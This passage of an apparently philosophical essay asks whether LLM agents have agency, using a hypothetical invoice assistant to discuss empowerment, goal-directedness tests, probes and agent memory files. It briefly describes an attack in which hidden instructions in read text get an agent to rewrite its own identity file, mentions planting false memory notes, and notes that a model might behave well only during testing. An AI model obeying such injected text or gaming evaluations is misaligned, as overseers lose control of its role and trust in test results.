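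*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that if a model stops pursuing a task once the harness is removed, the objective came from outside the model, which would let us find the boundary by experiment. Version C's persistence would then count as external, because without its timer it would never check for the supplier's answer. But the test only shows that the behaviour depends on the part that was removed. A clerk with damage to the hippocampus might forget the query too, and nobody would conclude that the clerk's memory had been external. A model that kept going without a harness would not show that it had an objective either, because a model with no objective also goes on producing text until it emits a stop signal.

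Barandiaran and Almendros's own example counts against using location to decide what is an agent. They compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs "to regain the agency that he lost". Leonard's notes are as external as version C's, and Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. If Leonard is an agent and version C isn't, the reason must be something other than where they keep their notes.

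Barandiaran and colleagues draw a more principled boundary, on which a process belongs to a system if it depends on other processes in the system, supports others, and would run down if cut off from them. Version C's notes depend on the model's output and affect what the model does later. Version C never changes the model's parameters, although they affect everything it does. On mutual dependence alone, the notes therefore fit the definition of internal better than the model does. Version C still fails the full test, because a file on a disk doesn't run down when left alone.

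This test may also count against GIC. Barandiaran and colleagues say regulation has to come from the whole system, and they treat a subsystem that enforces a fixed norm as an external constraint. Version C's spending cap is a clear example of such a constraint. GIC's configurator is also a separate component, and whether it would be any more internal than the cap depends on how far the rest of the system can keep changing it.

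### Goals that come from training

Suppose the company deleted version C's standing instructions and trained the model on thousands of invoices until it handled the inbox without them. The goal would now be internal in the sense that it was stored in the parameters. But the company would still have chosen it, and version C would send the packaging firm the same email. If moving the goal into the parameters were enough to make it agentive, "agentive" would mostly describe where engineers had stored the goal.

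Requiring the goal to originate in the system has the opposite problem, because people don't originate all their goals either. Evolution gave them hunger, and other people taught them to want good marks or a tidy desk. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a tradition in developmental psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, which holds that even the self comes from outside. Adults treat children as selves by naming them, talking to them and holding them accountable before the children have fully become selves.

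Barandiaran and colleagues allow a norm to come from society as long as the individual internalises it, acts on it, and is in some way affected by success or failure. They exclude systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed, which is how Barandiaran and Almendros see the training of language models. Butlin, by contrast, thinks that learning from rewards can give a system goals even though engineers choose the rewards. The dispute is therefore more about whether results must continue to matter to the system after it has been given a goal than about who first supplied that goal.

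In version C they matter only a little. A failed query can lead to a new note that changes a sub-goal, such as whether to question this supplier's dates. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) makes the bolder claim that agentic AI can represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. Version C's sub-goals are partly its own, but its main goal is not. If it wrote itself a note to stop filing invoices, the harness would load the company's instructions again at the next run.

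### Self-maintenance as a requirement

Barandiaran and colleagues deny that requiring an agent to sustain itself excludes software by definition. They hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a self-sustaining network could consist of chemical reactions, brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions don't mention life, and considers whether groups, or people combined with machines, could meet them. Barandiaran and Almendros think genuine digital agency may still be possible.

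The definition does assume that an agent must have something at stake, which is harder to justify. Suppose the company gave version C computing time for each invoice it filed correctly, and shut it down permanently when the time ran out. Mistakes would then threaten its existence. Yet on Monday the same model would compare the same two dates and send the same email. If the email wasn't an action before, it is hard to see how this rule could make it one.

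A defender could reply that this threat is just another rule imposed by the company, whereas a bacterium is fragile because its parts decay unless the whole keeps working, which nobody had to arrange. This explains well why sugar matters to a bacterium. It explains less well what makes one step a means to another, which is the question Foster and Miehling and colleagues were trying to answer.

People also act in ways that don't help them survive, as when someone runs into a burning house to save a stranger. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a person sustains habits and an identity as well as a body, and that the rescuer may be preserving that identity. This is plausible, but it makes self-maintenance a much looser requirement than it was for the bacterium, and one that is easier for software to meet. If version C's notes expired unless it used them, its practice of checking the packaging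 firm's dates would survive only through repetition, rather like a habit.

Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition a proposal, open to revision, and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of "agency". One can therefore agree that a wrong date does version C no harm and still think that version C selected the email to get the date confirmed.

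## How to test whether the system itself is choosing

All the views so far depend on being able to tell a step that version C selected from a step that its designers had fixed. Foster's distinction between generating a course of action and executing one depends on this, as does Xing and colleagues' distinction between a system and its scaffolding. The email to the packaging firm isn't enough on its own to show that version C chose to send it, because a programmer could have written a rule that sends the same email.

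Computer scientists have proposed more exact tests. Some measure how much difference a system's actions can make. Others change the effects of those actions and check whether the system responds.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of how much control an animal or machine has over what happens next. One of its examples was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised that having more available moves is usually an advantage. But counting available actions isn't enough in general, because two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

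They therefore treated acting as sending a signal through a noisy channel, with the outcome as the signal that arrives at the other end. If someone who sees only the outcome Y can work out which action A the agent took, then the action made a difference. Information theory measures this with mutual information:

I(A;Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and H(A | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the outcome. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value that the mutual information can take:

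Emp = max over p(a) of I(A;Y)

where p(a) is the probability of each action, and the maximum is over every way of setting those probabilities.

An alarm that rings at seven has only one possible action, with probability 1, so H(A) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. There is no uncertainty about the action for the outcome to reduce, so the alarm's empowerment is 0 bits.

Now suppose version C could do any of four things with the misdated invoice. It could file it, query the supplier, pass it to a clerk or hold it until Thursday. If each action leads to a different outcome, then H(A | Y) = 0, because the outcome always reveals the action. The uncertainty about the action is greatest when all four are equally probable:

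H(A) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

If passing the invoice to a clerk and holding it had the same result, only three distinct outcomes would remain, and version C's empowerment would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Empowerment measures what a system could bring about, whatever it usually does, so the formula takes a maximum to make sure a rare but important option still counts. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. If the agent took all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit, because the outcome would almost always be the same. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could take the unusual action half the time.

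The calculation also works for sequences of actions. Version C has 100,000 possible sequences of five tool calls, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The real figure would be far lower because many sequences would produce the same result.

### A schedule mistaken for a choice

The result depends on labelling the right thing as the action. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses two checks on small simulated systems to show how this can go wrong. In the first check, the system had only one action. Its state kept changing, but its empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps, so activity alone doesn't count as control.

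In the second system, an external schedule determined what happened next and the system's own actions had no effect. When Tsiokos modelled the schedule as part of the environment, empowerment was again 0 bits. When the schedule was wrongly modelled as the system's action, the same system appeared to have 1 bit of empowerment.

Version A's actions can vary without version A choosing between them. Suppose the company's accounting calendar switches the folder for new invoices on the first of each month. The log would show some invoices filed under November and others under December, and an analyst might mistakenly count this as a choice between two actions, although the calendar determines the folder. Similarly, the message and the programmer's rule together determine whether version A files a message or leaves it for a clerk. Once we hold the message and the date fixed, version A has one possible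 action and 0 bits.

With the message fixed, version C seems to do better, because the harness would accept several calls. But even Foster accepts that a trained model is a fixed function when it runs. If we hold constant everything the model receives, including any random numbers used to pick words, it too has only one possible output. The score therefore depends on which causes the analyst holds fixed, and the formula doesn't specify which ones to fix.

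Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. They assume that something selects the action and calculate how much the selection could matter.

Tsiokos also compared two simulated worlds that differed only in whether the sequence of moves mattered. Over one step, median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits where sequence mattered and 1.12 bits where it did not. A test of single actions can therefore miss some of a system's control. For instance, Version C's query to the supplier was useful only because Version C had looked up the order first.

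### The random sender

Suppose the company replaced version C's model with a program that rolls a four-sided die to choose which of four emails to send. If each email has a different effect, the program's empowerment is 2 bits, the same as version C's in the earlier example. Yet the program doesn't use the invoice and has no goal.

A score of zero is therefore more informative than a high one. It means nothing the system could do would change the outcome, so the system can't be steering it. A high score shows only that the system's actions make a difference.

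One possible fix is to measure what the system actually does. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines "effective empowerment", which replaces the maximum with the agent's own pattern of behaviour. At first this seems worse. The random sender still scores 2 bits, while an agent that always makes the same sensible choice in a given situation scores 0, because its action is fully predictable.

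Song and colleagues partly avoid this by giving agents many different goals and leaving the goals out of the calculation. An agent that pursues its goals will then act differently in similar situations, with different outcomes. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites, the four models they tested generally had higher effective empowerment where they performed better. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four kinds of site. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices.

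The random sender's problem reappeared in a customer-service test. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which the method counted as control.

The measure is more useful for noticing when an agent gains power. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment was higher when it typed a valid login than when it typed an invalid one. Similarly, giving version C the login to the company's bank account would increase its empowerment, even though it would still only be trying to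 get invoices filed.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that the random sender fails. The test is the source of Miehling and colleagues' condition that an agent must adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it fails this condition because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

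Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares, starting in the middle. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

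If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese should start heading left. The figures also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, because the mouse will then usually end up on the side it didn't choose.

The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps from repeated trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese secretly after it has settled on a policy, the mouse's failure to respond shows only that it didn't know.

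A further test can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cares only about cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. If it keeps responding, its position matters to it for some other reason.

We can run the same kind of test on the invoice systems. Suppose the company's document store changes overnight, and the command that used to file an invoice now deletes it. We tell each version through an inbox message that describes the change but doesn't say what to do about it.

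Version A finds no "invoice" in the subject line, so it leaves the message for a clerk and goes on deleting invoices. Version B labels the message "other", carries out the steps for that label, and then deletes the next invoice too. Its model may represent the message accurately, but the code provides no way to act on it. In both cases a programmer has to rewrite the software. Version C can stop using the command. It can then save the attachments elsewhere if it has a suitable tool, or alert a clerk if it doesn't. If it does so, the running system has adapted. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model would do this reliably.

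The test needs controls. A programmer who foresaw the problem could make version A pass by giving it a rule that stops filing whenever a message contains the words "now deletes". The tester should therefore try several changes, including some that no programmer is likely to have anticipated. Version C could also fail for a reason the test isn't meant to detect, such as the harness not loading the message in a later run.

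Version C might also pass for the wrong reason, if the word "deletes" makes the model cautious. We can check by adapting the cheese experiment and telling version C that a backup now restores every deleted invoice to the correct folder within a minute. Deletion no longer prevents filing, so a system trying to get invoices filed has no reason to avoid the command. If version C still avoids it, the word may be the cause, although version C might also be avoiding the command in case the backup fails.

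Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training has ended, because it no longer changes. They instead count the training process as part of the agent. Version C's model doesn't change after training either, but it can receive the news as text and respond differently without retraining. As in the earlier objection to Foster, one can still describe this as a single large policy that already covered such messages. On that description, the test shows that the policy is sensitive to what its actions achieve, but not that the system produced a new policy.

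They treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat that an electrician wired backwards fails the test on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the wiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Version A and its programmer would likewise pass the invoice test together, so the answer depends on what we include in the system.

### Frame-dependence

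In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make this a general claim. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting one's behaviour to those goals. They argue that we can decide whether a system meets each condition only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior decisions about what to count.

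In physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Software offers even more places to draw the boundary. Someone could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. The table shows how the choice affects the invoice test.

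| Where we draw the boundary | Version A after the message | Version C after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Has no model | Can suggest a remedy but can't carry it out |
| Running software | Goes on deleting invoices | Can change what it does |
| Software and its programmer | Adapts when the programmer rewrites the rule | Can adapt with or without the programmer |

The other conditions raise similar problems. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model, a point that Abel and colleagues take from Kenton and colleagues. Goals are even harder to identify, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that of always sending the same signal. To rule out such cases, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. One option, based on the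 intentional stance, is to count a goal as meaningful if it helps us predict what the system will do.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. Version A adapts every morning if handling different messages differently is enough, but it never adapts if its rule has to change, because that rule stays the same. The same is true of version C if we treat its trained model as the rule.

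Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that the argument makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of the system. They prefer to look at how the system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

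- Class I systems react to inputs without any memory.
- Class II systems have internal states that record past inputs, but combine them with new inputs by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues think only class III systems can have agency, though being in class III isn't enough.

This test also needs a frame, because someone has to decide what counts as version C's rule before classifying it. If the rule is the arithmetic of its model, then its notes are stored states and it belongs to class II. If the rule includes the notes, which affect how version C handles each new invoice, then version C changes its own rule and belongs to class III.

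The answer is still a fact, even though it depends on the frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the ground, and both can be measured. Likewise, once we draw the boundary around the running software, it is a fact that version A goes on deleting invoices. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the purpose of a question often favours one frame over another. If the company wants to know whether the inbox will cope with a change over the weekend, when the programmer is at home, the boundary should exclude the programmer. It should include the programmer if the company wants to know who should have prevented the deletions.

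### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A researcher who has chosen a boundary can test how far the system inside it pursues a goal. A simple success rate won't do, because it also depends on skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its relevant ability a model uses when it has a goal. Their score is

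GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the average performance of random actions, and R* is the performance we would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. Suppose random stacking produces towers averaging 15 cm, and a model with a certain skill at measuring blocks should manage 19 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/4, or 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited skill allows.

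The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a typical error of about 10%, but the model could repeat measurements any number of times. In another task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required the model to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these difficulties.

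To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to find the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how well the model would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

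Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

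The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the method measures something fairly stable about each model. It also measures something other than skill, since GPT-4o was excellent at building a given set of towers but received a lower score because it was no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. To check whether longer conversations could explain the poor results, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to organise the whole task, so length didn't fully explain the results.

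A model with a low score may still have a goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, and the model may have been pursuing a different one.

A high score doesn't show that the model is choosing, either. A short script that measured every block a hundred times and stacked the two tallest would score close to 1, even though a programmer had fixed every step. The score measures how well behaviour serves a goal, whereas the invoice test shows what the system does when the way to serve that goal changes.

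### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with measurements of activity inside a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model could see the whole maze. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. But rotating the maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following habits such as heading right.

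Some mazes also contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. An observer who saw only the runs with a door would have concluded that the model fetched the key just to reach the goal.

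They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the maze from the model's internal activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could correctly identify about 75% of the squares in the maze, but it usually located the model's position and the goal only approximately. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. So when the model made a wrong move, it may often have been heading sensibly for the goal using an inaccurate internal map.

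However, only 82.5% of the model's moves were right for the maze the probe recovered, compared with about 87% for the real maze. If the model was using an internal map, the probe hadn't captured it fully. Arghal and colleagues got a better match when they allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the maze fell to about 60%, but a second kind of probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning. The model's activity seems to shift from describing the maze to selecting a move.

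To test whether the model uses the information that the probes found, Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity from one run into another in which the model or the goal was in a different place, and checked whether the model's moves changed. Copying one layer of the network at a time had no effect. The moves changed only when they copied every layer at once, at either the text of the maze or the point just before the model's answer. They therefore leave open how the map they found is connected to the moves.

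Behavioural tests leave an even larger gap, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model could plan a route, recall a similar maze from its training or follow a rule of thumb that happens to work. It could also behave well during a test because doing so serves some other goal. Luck can also affect the results. Kagan and colleagues give the example of a poker player who makes better decisions than anyone else at the table and still loses. More tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but a long enough list of rules written in advance could produce any finite set of results.

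The company that runs version C can change what its model receives, though it probably can't examine the model's internal activity. It could replay Monday's session many times, changing only the date of the purchase order from the 24th to the 1st, so that the invoice no longer comes before the order. If version C stops sending the query to the packaging firm, and sends it again when the company restores the original date, then the mismatch between the dates led it to write. The replays wouldn't show how the model got from the two dates to the email.

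## Whether memory preserves a pattern of selection and interpretation

The company can't tell from replaying Monday's session whether version C will treat the packaging firm's invoices the same way in January. By then, the model will have nothing from Monday except what the harness loads. If version C makes choices in a consistent way over time, that consistency probably depends partly on its stored notes.

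A note can affect which details version C checks on an invoice and which tool it calls next (selection). It can also affect what version C takes a detail to be evidence of (interpretation). For example, a clerk who knows the packaging firm takes an early date to be a mistake, while a new clerk may suspect fraud.

### From a record to a choice

A survey of agent memory by Du (2026), *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop in which an agent writes records, manages them and reads them back. In slightly simplified form, the loop is

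a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o)

where x is the new input, M is the stored memory, g is the goal and a is the action. R retrieves part of the memory, π is the model's way of choosing an action, and U produces the updated memory M′, using the action and its result o. The action depends on R(M, x), the part of the memory that comes back, so a note that stays in storage has no effect.

Suppose the packaging firm sends another invoice in January. The note about its dates has to get through four steps before it can influence what version C does.

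The note the model wrote on Monday already involved some interpretation. The model used two cases, the wrong month in October and the early date in November, to conclude that the supplier misdates invoices. It could have saved only the dates and left later runs to draw their own conclusions.

The next step is consolidation, in which the system turns records of particular events into a general one. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent replaces these records with the rule that the user prefers the day before the month. The same events can support different rules. Version C's two cases fit "this supplier is careless with dates", but might also fit "this supplier dates its invoices from the day it quoted the price". An agent with the first rule would query the January invoice, while one with the second might file it under the date of the order.

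Consolidation can also lose information, which Du calls summarisation drift. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and keeps summarising its history. After a week, it has compressed 350 turns at least three times. A first-day instruction never to call a live database directly may have disappeared because it came up only once. Similarly, "check this supplier's dates against the order" could shrink to "occasional paperwork problems".

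In January the harness has to retrieve the note. Many systems search for stored text that resembles the new input, but the most similar record isn't always the most useful. An email that reads "Invoice attached, thank you" resembles hundreds of others, so this kind of search could miss the note. A search by sender would find it, unless the firm had changed its email address.

The harness then inserts the note into the model's context. Du reports that models recall information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from the beginning or end, so the note's position matters. The harness may also present the note as a rule or as background, which could affect how much weight the model gives it.

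The note can affect a choice only once it is in the model's context. The model may then look up the order before filing the invoice, and it may read an early date as a familiar mistake. The company can check for these effects by running the January invoice many times with the note and many times without it.

The loop can also reinforce itself. Version C now checks the packaging firm's dates more carefully than anyone else's, so it will find more of that firm's mistakes and write more notes about them. Another supplier may be just as careless without Version C ever writing a note about it.

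### Logs, preferences, plans, skills and roles

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, keeps much of this material in text files that its user can open. *Autoreflection* describes four of them. SOUL.md holds the agent's characteristics and loads each time the agent wakes. IDENTITY.md describes how the agent appears to others. MEMORY.md is a compressed history, and the agent often does the compressing. HEARTBEAT.md goes with the scheduled wake-ups. The files work with any language model.

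Stored records affect later runs in different ways. To show the differences, the table lists what would change if someone deleted each of version C's records, and gives the nearest equivalent in OpenClaw.

| Record | Example from version C | Nearest equivalent in OpenClaw | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that nobody consults | The full transcript of Monday's session | A saved transcript | Later runs stay the same, though an auditor loses evidence |
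| Preference | "The clerk wants one summary a day" | An entry in MEMORY.md | Version C may pick a different option where several would do |
| Plan | The reminder to check for a reply on Thursday | An entry in HEARTBEAT.md | Nobody follows up the query |
| Learned skill | A saved script that compares invoices with orders, if the company allowed one | A skill file | Version C has to work out the procedure again, and may do it differently |
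| Role | The standing instructions | SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | Version C may approach every message differently |

A complete log can still fail to preserve a way of choosing. A role file can influence every run, while a preference matters only in the few cases it covers. The note about the packaging firm falls between a fact and a skill because it records something about the supplier and what to do about it.

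Some designers keep an agent's role separate from its memory. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that uses files named SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, with separate headings and update rules. It says that mixing the two makes an agent's behaviour shift unpredictably as its memory grows. Separating them doesn't guarantee a stable role, however. According to *Autoreflection*, an attacker can get an OpenClaw agent to edit its own SOUL.md by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, if the agent has permission to change the file.

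Zhu and Cai make a related point about the word "persistent", which they think covers several separate things. Leaving aside lasting permissions, they list five:

- interaction persistence, which keeps the conversation going from one turn to the next
- task persistence, which lets work pause and resume
- episodic memory, which stores observations and reflections from earlier encounters
- skill persistence, which keeps procedures that the agent has learned
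- environmental persistence, which means that the world stays changed, or goes on changing, when the agent isn't looking

Version C has the first three. It has no lasting skills unless the company lets it save scripts. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, has them because it stores working code and reuses it. Environmental persistence requires no memory in the agent. The supplier's reply arrives on Wednesday whether or not version C has a record of asking for it, and even version A works in an environment that persists. An agent can therefore run for years without a lasting way of interpreting what it finds.

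### Memory as another form of context

Perrier and Bennett doubt that any of these files gives an agent a stable identity. They name four conditions something must meet before we can treat it as an agent. We must be able to identify it and tell it apart from its surroundings. It must keep its identity while running (continuity) and across sessions (persistence), and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

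Perrier and Bennett argue that four features of language models get in the way. The models are stateless, their outputs are partly random, and they are sensitive to small changes in wording. They also receive everything as text, so they respond to descriptions of the world and may miss whatever the descriptions leave out. External memory doesn't remove these features, because the model itself never changes. As Perrier and Bennett write, "Memory is just another form of context."

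They add that memory can make an agent harder to identify. Suppose the company runs a second assistant for customer refunds on the same model, and the two share half their notes. We could count two agents, or one agent with two sets of files. If the harness also swaps notes by task, even version C, which handles invoices, may not be the same from one hour to the next.

One objection is that people and companies also vary over time without losing their agency. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a company persists because legal practice is reliable, whereas a language-model agent may change when someone rewrites its description. Another objection is that identity doesn't matter if the system works. Perrier and Bennett accept this for low-stakes uses, but not where mistakes would be serious. They also suspect that making an agent more predictable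 makes it less versatile.

The argument combines a claim about where state is stored with a claim about how reliably the model uses it. The first claim is true of the model but not of the whole system. Version C's database changes after every run, and those changes affect later runs, which is what engineers normally mean by state. A payroll program also keeps its records outside its code, but the payroll system as a whole isn't normally called stateless. Du compares an agent's memory to the "belief state" in decision theory, a summary of the past that stands in for facts the agent can't observe directly.

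The claim about reliability is harder to dismiss, because the same note might lead to a query on Monday and to nothing in January, and more storage would not prevent that. Perrier and Bennett consider the size of the problem largely an empirical question, and recommend measuring it before and during an agent's use.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* gives a reason not to dismiss an AI system's memory just because it is stored outside the model. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought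 about it. The notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so they see no good reason to deny that he had the belief just because the notebook is outside his body.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as part of someone's mind. They count Otto's notebook because he consults it constantly, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information at some point in the past and wrote it down for that reason, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

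Version C meets some of these conditions. Its harness looks for notes at the start of every run, so in one respect it is more dependable than Otto, who has to remember to open his notebook. But Otto can leaf through the pages, while the model may receive only what a search returns. If the search misses the note about the packaging firm, that note is not readily available for that run.

Trust is a harder criterion to apply, because an attacker can plant a false note, so a careful designer wants version C to check important notes before acting on them. The more often it checks, the less it resembles Otto, who simply believes what he reads. People sometimes doubt their memories too, so occasional checking shouldn't count against version C, but a system that treated every note as an unconfirmed report would be using its notes more like a filing cabinet than a memory. Past acceptance is also uncertain,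 because the model wrote the note on Monday but a clerk or an overnight process may have rewritten it since.

More importantly, Otto is already an agent without his notebook. He wants to see the exhibition, and he would still have wants and habits if he lost the book. Clark and Chalmers ask how far his mind extends, whereas Perrier and Bennett ask whether there is a lasting agent for the notes to belong to. Otto's brain also works with only one notebook, while the same model may be serving thousands of other companies at once, each with its own notes.

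The comparison therefore answers part of Perrier and Bennett's argument, because a note can belong to an agent's memory even though it reaches the model as context. But it can't establish whether version C reads its notes steadily enough for them to work like Otto's. Similarly, in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) adopt the practical idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, but they don't commit to the claim about minds.

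Zhou and colleagues also use the psychologist Donald Norman's idea that an external aid changes the task. A shopping list replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it on paper, without improving the shopper's memory. Version C's note likewise means the model doesn't have to work out from old invoices that the firm's dates are unreliable. The model still has to recognise that the note applies to the current invoice.

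### Recalling a note and acting on it

The early evidence that memory matters came from Smallville, the simulated town that Park and colleagues built. For *Generative Agents* (2023), they removed parts of the agents' software and asked people to judge how believable the agents' answers were in interviews. The judges' rankings produced these ratings:

| Version | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
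| Without reflection (drawing general conclusions from memories) | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers answering in character | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Each removal lowered the rating, and removing memory along with the other two made the largest difference between versions of the software. The drop in rating from removing reflection suggests that drawing conclusions from memories also helped. But an agent with no memory can hardly give a believable account of its week, so the interviews mainly tested whether an agent could describe itself and its past. The full agents also embellished what they remembered and sometimes failed to retrieve the right memory.

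Later tests measured whether agents could find facts in long conversations, and systems became very good at this. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests leave out the use of memory to decide what to do. Its benchmark has 701 tasks with an average of about seven subtasks each, and later subtasks depend on earlier ones.

In one kind of task, an agent buys related products over several sessions. If it bought a 75-inch television earlier, it must later choose a long enough stand without being reminded of the television's size. In another, the agent plans a group holiday as new travellers join. One traveller might ask for a hotel rated at least two levels higher than Rebecca's, so the agent has to remember where Rebecca is staying. He et al. found that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, a standard recall test, did poorly on these tasks.

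*Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several memory designs on two of the benchmark's domains, using the small model Qwen3-8B. On 270 group-travel tasks, every design scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even on the more lenient of the benchmark's progress scores. This suggests that a better memory store can't make up for a model that is unable to use what the store returns. The similar scores don't show that the designs are equally good, because a model this weak may fail whatever notes it receives.

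A recall test would measure whether version C can name the supplier that misdates invoices. A test like MemoryArena would measure whether it checks the date when it receives an invoice from that supplier. Version C could pass once by luck. To find a stable pattern of selection, the company would have to send many such invoices, vary the wording of the emails and the position of the note, and record how often version C checked the date. It should also include invoices from other suppliers, since an agent that checked every date would pass without using the note. A success rate on MemoryArena doesn't separate these cases.

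### The swap test

Suppose version C reliably checks the packaging firm's dates. The habit might come from its notes, or the model might have checked without them. One way to test this is to swap the memories of two copies of the same model. Copy A has spent a year handling invoices from suppliers who misdate them, and copy B from suppliers who send duplicates. After the swap, both receive the same new invoices. If copy B starts checking dates and copy A starts looking for duplicates, the pattern comes from the notes. If each copy keeps its old habit, the pattern comes from something else in its configuration.

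The company can then keep copy A's notes and replace the model. If the new model still checks dates, the pattern has survived the change.

The result will often be partial, so it helps to have a score. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, use

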